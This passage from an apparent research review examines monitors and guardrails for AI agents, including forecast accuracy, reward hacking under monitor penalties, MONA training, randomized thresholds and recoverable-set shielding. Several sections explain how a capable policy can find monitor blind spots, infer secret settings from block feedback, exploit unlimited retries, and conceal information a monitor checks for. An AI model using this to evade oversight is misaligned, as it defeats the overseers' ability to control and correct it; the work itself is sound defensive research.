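Even a cooperative agent can make a forecast out of date by responding to it. ProbGuard learns its probabilities before deployment and doesn't update them. When it warns the household agent that leaving the stove on is dangerous, the agent may turn the stove off, as intended. But those probabilities still describe how the agent behaved in the recorded runs, so the next forecast may be wrong. Pandya and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem because it doesn't forecast the agent's own behavior.

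## How far those forecasts can be trusted

Most tests of predictive guardrails compare how safely an agent behaves with and without one. An improvement doesn't prove that the guardrail's forecasts were correct or that they caused it. Zhao and colleagues examined these points separately. They varied how much control the forecasts had over the agent, compared the forecasts with what happened next, and then replaced them with misleading or meaningless text.

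### More prediction, mixed results

The first experiment had three settings. In one, the agent had no forecasts. In the advisory setting, it could query a world model about a proposed action and was free to ignore the forecast. In the enforced setting, a gate checked proposed actions and blocked those with a high predicted risk. After a block, the agent had to propose another action, which the gate also checked. The world model was a language model that forecast consequences in words, as in SafePred, and usually the same model served as both agent and world model.

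Four models acted as agents in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital office tasks, and its safety score, which ranges from 0 to 100, falls when an agent oversteps limits on tools, files or information. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, and the figures below give the percentage that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

| Acting model | Digital: none | Digital: advisory | Digital: enforced | Household: none | Household: advisory | Household: enforced |
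|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 22.98 | 24.22 | 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 20.38 | 20.00 | 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 28.29 | 28.86 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 27.50 | 22.00 | 26.00 |

Enforced prediction raised all four safety scores on digital tasks, but on household tasks it helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash. It used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction on digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Digital task-completion scores fell from 85.7 to 77.3 for GLM-5.3-Flash and from 89.8 to 85.2 for GPT-5.6-Terra.

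Advisory prediction lowered the digital safety score of two models. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model on household tasks, so forecasts can't have caused its result to fall from 27.5% to 22.0%. The drop for Qwen3.5-27B looks more reliable, because its score also fell, by 5.9 and 4.8 points, when two other models supplied the forecasts.

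On digital tasks, the agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. Agents sometimes took a zero-risk forecast as confirmation of their existing plans. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report, received a zero-risk forecast and filed the report as planned. The benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

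### Why accuracy hides missed harm

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves on recorded runs, asking language models whether a particular later action would break a safety rule. They used seven predictors, five in each environment. The horizon was up to six actions on digital tasks and three on household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

Several predictors had much lower *recall*, the share of risky actions they flagged, beyond the first action. Their accuracy, the share of all answers that were correct, stayed fairly stable. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If a share ρ of actions is risky, then

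$$\text{accuracy}=\rho\times\text{recall}+(1-\rho)\times\text{specificity}$$

where specificity is the share of harmless actions that the predictor correctly labels harmless. Suppose 5% of actions are risky and specificity is 99%. If recall falls from 80% to 20%, the predictor misses four times as many risky actions, but its accuracy falls only from 98% to 95%. A predictor that never raised an alarm would also be 95% accurate.

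The decline varied between models. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate the environments that agents work in, kept fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly. Access to the task's full safety rules could improve recall. Simulating the intermediate steps did not reliably help. At six actions ahead, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate when it simulated each step, but it flagged fewer of the risky actions.

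This test is stricter than a lookahead monitor needs. If a predictor predicts a leak at the third action and the leak comes at the fourth, it gets both actions wrong, although a monitor only has to predict that a leak will happen within the horizon. Even an excellent predictor would also make some mistakes, because the agent could have continued differently from the recorded run. The results therefore probably overstate how much harm a monitor would miss.

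### What happens when the forecast is wrong

Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts in the enforced setting on digital tasks. When they replaced each explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark about folders, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the same change lowered both scores.

The paper concludes that an agent can become safer without making proper use of the forecast. However, the experiment replaced only the explanations shown to the agent with irrelevant text. The gate still used the original risk judgement to decide which actions to block. The result suggests that the explanations added little to Qwen3.5-27B's safety, but it doesn't show how much the risk judgement added. The explanations did seem to help the agent finish its tasks, perhaps because they told it what to change.

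In another version, the researchers reversed the forecasts, so the gate blocked actions it would have allowed and vice versa. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, while its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for completion. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so the safety score has to be read together with the completion score.

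The researchers also replaced the forecast with a real test, running each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checking the result against the available safety rules. This raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-27B or GLM-5.3-Flash, and all three agents still committed violations later in their runs. A sandbox test of one action has a horizon of 1, so it can't rule out harm that depends on what the agent does afterwards.

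A forecast can also identify a danger without preventing it. In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned an instruction to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulation. When the agent proposed the same action again, the predictor's output mentioned that the strip was still live but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate therefore allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

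### Foreseeing harm from acceptable steps

*PreAct-Bench* tests whether a predictor can tell how a run will end from only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The runs have five to ten steps and cover academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. In one example, someone running university admissions publishes the criteria, revises their weights and discusses how well applicants fit with particular staff. Each step is normal, but together they make it easier to favour candidates chosen in advance.

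The benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct. People averaged 0.907, although the researchers had excluded annotators who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815, and three guard models, which are trained to screen for unsafe content, scored between 0.175 and 0.261. Half the runs are unethical, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 0.667, which is higher than GPT-4o's score of 0.613.

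Most models did far worse when given less of the run. Gemma3-27B's average score fell from 0.839 to about 0.26 when it had only the first 40% of the acceptable steps. But GPT-5-mini, which had also generated the runs, scored almost as well as before, and GPT-4o scored higher. The small model Qwen3-0.6B also changed little, but it never scored above 0.667, which is the score a model would get by flagging every run.

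Models usually did worse when they reasoned before answering. Qwen3-30B's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588. In the unethical runs they missed, the Qwen models' written reasoning tended to accept official-looking procedures as legitimate or judge each step separately. Judging steps separately makes a language model behave like a stateless test, even when it has the whole history.

In real use, unethical runs would be much rarer than one in two, so false alarms would matter more. The researchers recalculated the results for a rate of 8%, based on the share of chatbot requests that are malicious. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical runs. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. None of the seven models compared both missed at most 25% of the unethical runs and was correct in at least 70% of its alarms.

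The true rate for agents could be lower still. If 1% of runs were harmful, and a monitor caught 90% of them but also flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

### Finding where the risk began

A monitor also needs to identify the step where things started to go wrong, since that may be the best point to intervene. For example, an agent rescheduling a meeting may send private notes to the wrong person because it skipped the earlier step of confirming the recipient.

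*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 runs without an attacker. The runs average 24 steps, and most are synthetic. Models had to detect risky runs, find the risky steps and identify the type of error.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best detection score of any model, 80.3 out of 100, while trained people scored 91.0. At finding the risky steps alone, the best models scored about 60 and people scored about 90. When the task also required choosing the right error type from twelve, the best model scored 37.9 and people scored 73.2. The scoring was lenient about position, since it accepted any answer within three steps of the correct one, a range of seven steps in an average run of 24.

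Wang and colleagues also cut off risky runs right after the first risky action and mixed them with partial safe runs. The best detection score on this mix was only 64.4, and the general-purpose models tended to answer "safe" too often. Unlike in *PreAct-Bench*, the input included the first risky action, so the models were failing to recognise a risk that had already begun.

Both benchmarks tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The benchmarks also used recorded runs, so neither measured whether an alarm would have prevented the harm.

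### Ordinary behavior and the policy being watched

A forecast with none of these errors can still be wrong about the agent being monitored. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that takes the history of a run and computes the probability that a given pattern will appear in the current and next k steps. Such a monitor therefore gives two agents with the same history the same forecast, even if they are about to act differently.

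ProbGuard and the monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori take their probabilities from recorded runs of ordinary agents. They therefore give an *average-case* forecast, which is the chance of harm if the agent behaves as the recorded agents did. A language model trained to predict how runs usually continue has a similar bias towards ordinary behavior.

Suppose an agent can take a harmful branch at every step, and ordinary agents do so 2% of the time. Let q be this ordinary rate, and let p be the rate for the policy being watched. If the choices at different steps are independent, the chances of harm within H steps are

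$$R_{\text{ordinary}}=1-(1-q)^H,\qquad R_{\text{watched}}=1-(1-p)^H$$

If an ordinary agent has a 2% chance of taking the harmful branch at each step (q = 0.02), its risk of harm over five steps (H = 5) is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. That is below the monitor's 15% alarm threshold, so the monitor lets the run continue. The forecast is accurate for ordinary agents, but if the watched policy always takes the harmful branch (p = 1), harm is certain and the monitor still raises no alarm.

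This example is an inference from how the monitors are built, and none of these studies measured such a case. It assumes that the monitor can't detect the harmful branch when the agent takes it. If it can, the monitor may still block the action at the last moment, but the forecast will have given no early warning. The example also assumes that the run looks ordinary until then. A policy heading for harm may first pass through states where ordinary agents also cause harm more often, which would raise the forecast.

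More ordinary runs would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't solve the problem, because ProbGuard's statistical guarantee limits only the error from having too few recorded runs. A longer horizon wouldn't distinguish the two policies either, since at nine steps the forecast rises to 16.6% and triggers the alarm for ordinary agents as well.

### Learning from the watched policy

One solution is to build the forecast from the watched policy's own runs, so that it estimates p instead of q. The designer can collect these runs in a sandbox, where harmful actions do no damage, but this works only if the policy also takes the harmful branch there. If it does so in one run in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

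The monitor could also keep updating the forecast while the agent works, an option ProbGuard leaves for future work. Suppose the 2% estimate comes from 20 harmful choices in 1,000 opportunities. If the monitor simply adds the watched policy's choices to these counts, the five-step forecast doesn't exceed 15% until the policy has taken the harmful branch 13 times. Giving recent choices more weight would raise the forecast sooner, but a few unlucky choices by an ordinary agent could then cause a false alarm.

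The designer also has to repeat the work whenever the policy changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a planner's surroundings react to what it does. The planner sets its safety distance from past prediction errors, but each policy update changes how the surroundings behave, so the old errors are no longer reliable. The paper's method measures the errors again for each version of the policy and adds a safety margin for the next update.

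That margin works only if there is a limit on how much an update can change behavior. If an update could turn a policy that takes the harmful branch 2% of the time into one that always takes it, the margin would have to cover a 100% chance of harm.

### Preparing for the worst case

A *worst-case* forecast assumes the most harmful policy available. In the example, it sets p to 1, so the monitor raises an alarm wherever the harmful branch is available. This catches the dangerous policy, but it also stops every ordinary agent in the same state, about 90% of which would have caused no harm in the next five steps.

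Making an average-case monitor stricter has a similar drawback. In ProbGuard's driving tests, raising the required chance of staying safe from 30% to 50% caused false alarms on 75% of the safe runs.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a range for each transition probability and calculates the highest risk those ranges allow. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, its risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations.

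Suppose the monitor puts the probability of taking the harmful branch at 1% to 3% per step. The highest five-step risk is then 14.1%, which is below the 15% threshold. If the range is 1% to 4%, the highest risk is 18.5%, so the monitor raises an alarm, even for ordinary agents whose true risk is 9.6%. A policy that always takes the branch lies far outside both ranges. Because the ranges represent uncertainty about the recorded system, they tend to narrow as more ordinary runs are recorded, which makes them even less likely to cover an unusual policy.

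Worst-case forecasts cause fewer false alarms when the unknown quantity has firm limits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use them for uncertain facts, such as whether a message is sensitive, rather than for the agent's future choices. In their example, one message has a 45% chance of being sensitive and another has a 25% chance. The chance that at least one is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent, and at most 70% without that assumption.

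A monitor that uses the 70% figure never underestimates the risk if the separate probabilities are correct, but it can block harmless work. With a threshold of 65%, it would block an action that depends on these messages even if the true risk were 59%.

An agent's choices have no such limit unless the designer restricts what the agent can do. For example, the designer could require a person to approve every external email the office agent sends after it opens a confidential file. If the reviewer catches every leak and information can leak only through external email, the worst-case risk falls to zero whatever the policy tries, but harmless emails also have to wait for approval.

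## What changes when the policy is capable and knows about the monitor

For an agent that makes mistakes at random, a monitor is a filter that removes some share of the harmful actions. For a policy that searches for the most rewarding plan, the same monitor is a constraint. If R(x) is the reward of a plan x, the policy looks for

$$\max_x R(x)\quad\text{subject to the monitor allowing every step of }x$$

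A harmful plan in a blind spot satisfies this constraint just as well as a harmless plan does, so the search can end there.

### Searching among the allowed plans

Suppose one plan in a thousand is both harmful and allowed by the monitor. An agent that chooses a plan at random will pick one of these 0.1% of the time. A search over n independent plans contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^n, which is 63% for 1,000 plans and 99.3% for 5,000.

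A better monitor lets fewer harmful plans pass, but a larger search can cancel the improvement. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful and passes, a search over 1,000 plans has a 9.5% chance of including at least one, but a search over 10,000 brings the chance back to 63%. These figures assume that plans are independent, whereas a model tends to propose variations on a few ideas. It may therefore need to search longer to find a harmful plan that passes, but once it does, variations on that plan will often pass too.

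The policy will also favor harmful plans only if they earn more reward. If reward is unrelated to harm, the highest-reward plan out of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of being one that is harmful and that the monitor allows, the same as a plan picked at random. If such plans always earn the most, the chance is 63%. In the crossroads environment of Brorholt and colleagues, the dangerous road earned nearly twice as much as the safe one, which was enough for the policy to choose it.

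The policy also needs some way to tell which plans will pass. Suppose 2% of all plans are harmful and the monitor blocks 95% of those, so that one plan in a thousand is harmful and passes. A policy that prefers harmful plans but knows nothing about the monitor will raise an alarm with 19 of every 20 harmful plans it tries. This protection disappears if the policy knows the monitor's rules or has feedback from many earlier attempts.

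To cause harm beyond the monitor's horizon, a policy must also plan many steps ahead. A policy that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 40-step plan only 13% of the time, but at 99.5% per step it succeeds 82% of the time. This limit therefore weakens as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's pre-deployment tests, many properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

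### Training under a monitor

None of this requires the policy to intend harm, because training is a search for whatever earns reward. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training changes the behavior the monitor has to detect.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They trained it on programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let it collect the reward without solving the problem. Exploiting such a loophole is called reward hacking. The prompts did not encourage the model to cheat. A monitor subtracted points whenever it detected a hack. One version was a larger language model that judged the answers, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

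Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking. Most runs with either monitor also ended in reward hacking, and the model's answers changed in ways that made the monitors less accurate. The model had no information about the monitors other than the penalty.

The researchers then simulated monitors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than the real ones, even where the real monitors had been more accurate before training. The rewards may explain this result. A hack earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it, but Wong and colleagues estimate that against the 90% simulated monitor, hacking earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A model that has learned a kind of hack the monitor always misses, however, earns the full 3.5 points every time.

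Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of how well a monitor will hold up in training. Four language-model judges scored about the same before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it, and less hacking remained when they were used.

Light or rare penalties didn't stop the hacking at all. Heavier ones suppressed it better but more often taught the model to lower the monitor's score. Under the heaviest penalty, which rose in proportion to that score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model rarely solved a problem. A gentler method drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. When the monitor was a probe, this kept the model from learning to shift its activations, but hacks that the probe had missed from the start still got through.

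Easier problems also reduced hacking, probably because honest work was then rewarded more often. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest problems ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hardest. In a second environment, where the model gave medical advice, combining easier problems with a lower alarm threshold and a more capable judge reduced hacking to the level of models trained without a loophole.

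These experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers already knew about. The monitors judged finished answers instead of forecasting later steps, so the rates don't carry over to lookahead monitors. The same incentive still applies to lookahead monitors, because a reward that depends on passing a forecast favours behaviour the forecast leaves out.

### Shortening the policy's horizon

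A designer can also limit how far ahead the policy learns to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step i to increase the whole sum

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr]$$

so an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. MONA replaces this with

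$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this approval without observing what the action leads to.

Suppose the office agent earns a reward when a client replies to an email. If confidential details make replies more likely, ordinary training will reinforce both the email and the earlier step of opening the confidential file. Under MONA, opening the file is rewarded only according to how the overseer judges it at the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. Ordinary training also gives the agent an incentive to influence the later ones.

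Researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. The researchers had told the model to write incorrect solutions at the outset, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it learned.

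In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Both training methods produced models that almost never triggered the monitor. But when the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, so it was still passing the information along undetected. The MONA model's performance stayed the same.

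The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused this concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that reward for a later outcome can produce behavior a monitor misses, but weaker evidence that models learn concealment from penalties.

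The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with the original work, ordinary training led to this reward hack in 91.5% of cases and MONA with perfect approval in none. When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise over more steps, it found the hack more often, but a longer horizon also made up for poor approval. Choosing a training horizon therefore involves a tradeoff between safety and performance, much as choosing a monitor's horizon does.

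Even when MONA works, the agent can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to recognise, such as the famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring and correcting individual hacks would be enough.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. Designers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a step. MONA doesn't remove tendencies that a model acquired elsewhere, either. Approval also must not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based it on how a frozen copy of the model would finish the loan task, the model again learned to pass along the nationality.

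In practice the overseer would probably be a learned model too. Heath tested a learned overseer in Camera Dropbox. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. These pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have learned too little either to hack or to do the intended task.

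A lookahead monitor that checks H steps is weakest against a policy that has learned to work towards rewards more than H steps away. MONA removes the training incentive to pursue such distant rewards, but it doesn't make the policy cautious. An agent that learns only from approval can still enter an irrecoverable state if the overseer fails to foresee the danger.

### Switching thresholds at random

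One natural response to an opponent who can plan around a fixed threshold is to keep changing the threshold. *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation* (Anand, Hassan and Sandberg, 2025) works out when this helps. In its setting, an attacker feeds false sensor readings to an industrial plant and tries to push it as far from its normal state as possible without triggering an alarm. The attacker knows the plant, the test and every threshold the operator might use. The operator picks one of these thresholds at random at each step.

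They use the measure from Urbina and colleagues, which plots the worst undetected impact against the average time between false alarms, τ. Switching between a low and a high threshold helps if this curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as τ grows. The average of two points on a concave curve lies below the curve, so switching allows less impact on average than one fixed threshold with the same average τ.

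With two sensors and a stateless test, the formulas in the paper make the impact proportional to √(2 ln τ), which gives this example:

| Threshold | τ (steps) | Undetected impact |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2.15 |
| High | 1,000 | 3.72 |
| Random choice, half and half | 505 on average | 2.93 on average |
| Fixed, with the same τ | 505 | 3.53 |

Switching lowers the average impact by 17%, but this result depends on averaging the times between false alarms. An operator who counts the false alarms instead gets one every 10 steps half the time and one every 1,000 steps the other half, or about one every 20 steps overall. A fixed threshold with that false-alarm rate allows an impact of only 2.44, so by this measure the operator is better off without switching.

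The worst-case impact also rises, from 3.53 to 3.72, because the high threshold is sometimes in force. This increase matters little if the plant recovers from each disturbance, but a lot if the harm can't be undone. An attacker who can't tell which threshold is in force can be sure of raising no alarm only by staying below the low one, which limits the impact to 2.15.

For the stateless test, Anand and colleagues prove that the curve is concave when the threshold is no higher than the number of sensors minus two. For an even number of sensors, they derive an exact condition, which held at every point they checked. With a single sensor, their plot of the squared impact is convex at very small τ, and a fixed threshold is better there. This happens only when false alarms come about every two steps or more often, which few operators would accept.

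The cumulative-sum test gives similar results. With one sensor and a fixed allowance for noise, switching reduces the average impact if the impact rises in proportion to the threshold. The researchers confirmed a straight-line relationship in a numerical example but didn't prove it in general. The result also holds for several sensors with the same threshold and equal noise.

This result assumes a plant that returns to normal by itself. In an unstable plant, an undetected attack can eventually cause unlimited deviation whatever the threshold, so switching can't help. A leak of records doesn't reverse itself either, so the result is a poor guide for the office agent.

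Switching between settings also can't expose harm that all of them miss. In the crossroads environment, a shield that chose at random between horizons of 50 and 75 steps would have missed the same harm as either horizon alone.

### Secrets and repeated attempts

Some detectors rely on a fixed secret. An early example is *Anagram*, by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, a detector for network attacks that stores the short byte sequences found in normal traffic and scores each packet by the share of its sequences that are new. A small abnormal part can have little effect on this score, so each installed detector also splits packets into two parts according to a secret random pattern, scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. An opponent would have to make the packet look normal under any possible split.

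With thresholds low enough to detect every attack in the test data, the random splits caused about as many false alarms on average as scoring whole packets, but the number varied more from one pattern to another. The researchers assume that the pattern stays secret until an attacker takes over the machine. They did not test how long the pattern would stay secret from an opponent who can keep trying.

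Every "allowed" or "blocked" answer from the monitor reveals something about the secret, though at most one bit, so in the worst case the policy needs only 20 answers to identify one setting among a million. After that, the secret gives no protection, and a plan that passed once will pass again.

Fresh randomness leaves the policy less to learn, but it doesn't protect against repeated attempts. If a harmful plan has a 1% chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts passes is 95%. If the monitor stops the run for review after three blocks, that chance falls to 3%.

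A randomized shield can fail badly when the agent can retry without penalty. If the crossroads shield chose at random between horizons of 75 and 100 steps each time the agent proposed the dangerous road, it would block half the proposals. An agent that proposed the road ten times would have a 99.9% chance of getting through. The designer can prevent this by drawing the horizon once per run, so that the same proposal always gets the same answer within a run.

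Many guardrails for language-model agents block an action, explain why and let the agent try again, which makes it awkward to limit retries. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the explanations seemed to help agents finish their tasks, but they also reveal more about the monitor than a bare refusal would. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent which rule it would break but withhold the risk score and threshold.

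A strict limit on blocked actions also requires a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, a harmless 200-step run will have about ten blocks, so a limit of three would stop nearly every such run. The monitor could instead count only repeated attempts at the same kind of action. It also has to count across copies of the agent, since 100 copies with three attempts each get 300 attempts in total.

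Training allows far more attempts than any deployed agent gets. In the programming environment, Wong and colleagues' model produced 256 answers at each of 400 training steps, or about 100,000 per run, and the monitor's response to them shaped what the model learned. Limiting retries after deployment does not undo what a policy has learned this way, which is a reason to keep at least one monitor out of training.

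A monitor that the policy has never encountered may share the weaknesses of one it has. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% on the same answers for three other language-model judges not used in training. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

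## Monitors that check whether a safe way back remains

Random thresholds, secret settings and limits on retries make a blind spot harder to find but don't remove it. To remove the blind spot that a short horizon causes, a designer can have the monitor check whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the system safe after the proposed action, instead of looking for harm within the next H steps. If the backup controller couldn't, the monitor blocks the action and the backup controller takes over.

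### The recoverable set

Miller and colleagues define this check for a system in which each action leads to exactly one next state. A set of states R is a *recoverable set* for a backup controller if it contains no unsafe states and, from every state in R, the controller's action leads to a state in R. Once the system is in R, the backup controller can therefore keep it there forever.

The monitor allows the untrusted controller's action only if the next state is in R. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's action. Miller and colleagues prove by induction that a system that starts in R never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the system is in R at some step. If the monitor allows the proposed action, it has checked that the next state is in R. If it blocks the action, the backup controller's action leads to a state in R by definition. A system that starts in R therefore stays there at every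 step, and R contains no unsafe states.

The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its actions, so it covers a policy that has trained against the monitor for a million steps as well as a faulty program. A capable policy may search for the most rewarding plan that the monitor allows, but no such plan reaches an unsafe state. The proof assumes that the monitor predicts the next state correctly and that the backup controller works as designed.

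Checking one step ahead is enough because a state belongs to R only if the backup controller can keep the system safe from there forever. The monitor checks again at the next step, so it doesn't have to forecast what the agent will do later. In Miller and colleagues' three-state example, a one-step lookahead monitor lets the system enter a doomed state. That state lies outside every recoverable set, so a monitor that checks R would block the move into it even if the harm were a hundred steps away.

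### Computing the largest set

For a system with a finite number of states, a procedure can find the largest set of safe states in which some controller can keep the system. It starts with all the safe states and deletes each one that has no action that keeps the system in the set. A deletion can leave other states without such an action, so the procedure repeats this step until there is nothing more to delete.

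Suppose a system has five states. From A, the agent can stay or go to B. From B, it can go to A or C. C leads only to D, and D leads only to X, which is unsafe.

| Round | Set at the start | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | D | Its only action leads to X |
| 2 | A, B, C | C | Its only action leads to D, which is no longer in the set |
| 3 | A, B | None | The agent can stay at A, and can go from B to A |

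The procedure keeps only A and B, so the monitor blocks the move from B to C. A monitor that checks only whether the agent can avoid X for one more step would allow that move, since C leads to D and D isn't unsafe. It would raise an alarm when the agent proposed moving to D, but by then the agent would have no other action.

The states left after k rounds are those from which the agent can stay safe for at least k more steps, so each round has the same effect as extending a lookahead monitor's horizon by one step. The procedure stops when a longer horizon would make no difference, so the designer doesn't need to know H\*, the longest delay between an irrecoverable state and the harm. The procedure runs before the agent starts, so the monitor only has to look up whether the next state is in the final set.

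Most systems also have parts that the agent doesn't control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats such a system as a game between the agent and its environment. In each round the environment moves first and the agent replies, and the agent wins if the system never reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. To find it, the procedure keeps a state only if, for every move the environment can make, the agent has a reply that leads back into the set.

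Suppose another program can sometimes close the route from B to A, which forces the agent to go to C. The procedure then deletes B as well, and the monitor has to keep the agent at A.

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues build from the winning region can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. They want it to interfere as little as possible. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses the term *most permissive shield* for the shield that allows the most actions in each state. In the original five-state example, this shield allows every move except the one from B to C.

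Alshiekh and colleagues' shield uses a simplified model of the environment with a limited number of states. The model doesn't have to be exact, but it must cover everything the real environment can do. Extra possibilities in the model can make the shield stricter but not less safe.

If chance affects the outcome, a shield can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state. In one test, an agent crosses slippery tiles near lava and has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. The shield makes the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava, and that distance depends on whether the designer sets the risk limit at 1% or 0.1%. An agent that trained without a shield earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

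When the designer doesn't know how the system moves, the set has to come from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to search for a set and a separate batch to certify it. The second batch matters because the search chooses a set that looks safe on the first batch, so the set will tend to look safer on that batch than it is.

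### One backup controller or all possible controllers

The deletion procedure considers every possible controller, while Miller and colleagues' definition applies to one particular backup controller. To find the recoverable set for that controller, the procedure must delete a state whenever the controller's action leads out of the set, even if another action would stay inside. The resulting set is never larger than the set found when any controller is allowed, and it is often smaller.

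Solving the game gives the designer the larger set and a strategy for staying inside it. But a designer who already has a trusted controller, such as an emergency brake, may find it much easier to analyse only that controller. Combining the larger set with a weaker backup controller would be unsafe, because the monitor would allow states from which only a better controller could recover.

Miller and colleagues give an example of how much reward can be lost by using the smaller set. A system starts in state q₀, where the backup controller keeps it and the untrusted controller moves it to q₁. From q₁, the backup controller takes the system to an unsafe state, but the untrusted controller returns it to q₀. The only nonempty recoverable set contains just q₀, so the monitor never lets the untrusted controller act. With no monitor, the untrusted controller would safely alternate between q₀ and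 q₁ forever. If each use of the untrusted controller earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the monitor reduces the total reward from 100 to 0.

However, this behavior is harmless only if the untrusted controller always returns from q₁. Miller and colleagues can count on this because their controller follows a fixed, known rule. A policy that is still learning, or that plans around the monitor, might do something else at q₁, where the backup controller can't help. The reward is therefore lost because the guarantee has to hold for any policy. The designer could recover it with a backup controller that also returns from q₁ to q₀, since both states would then be in the set.

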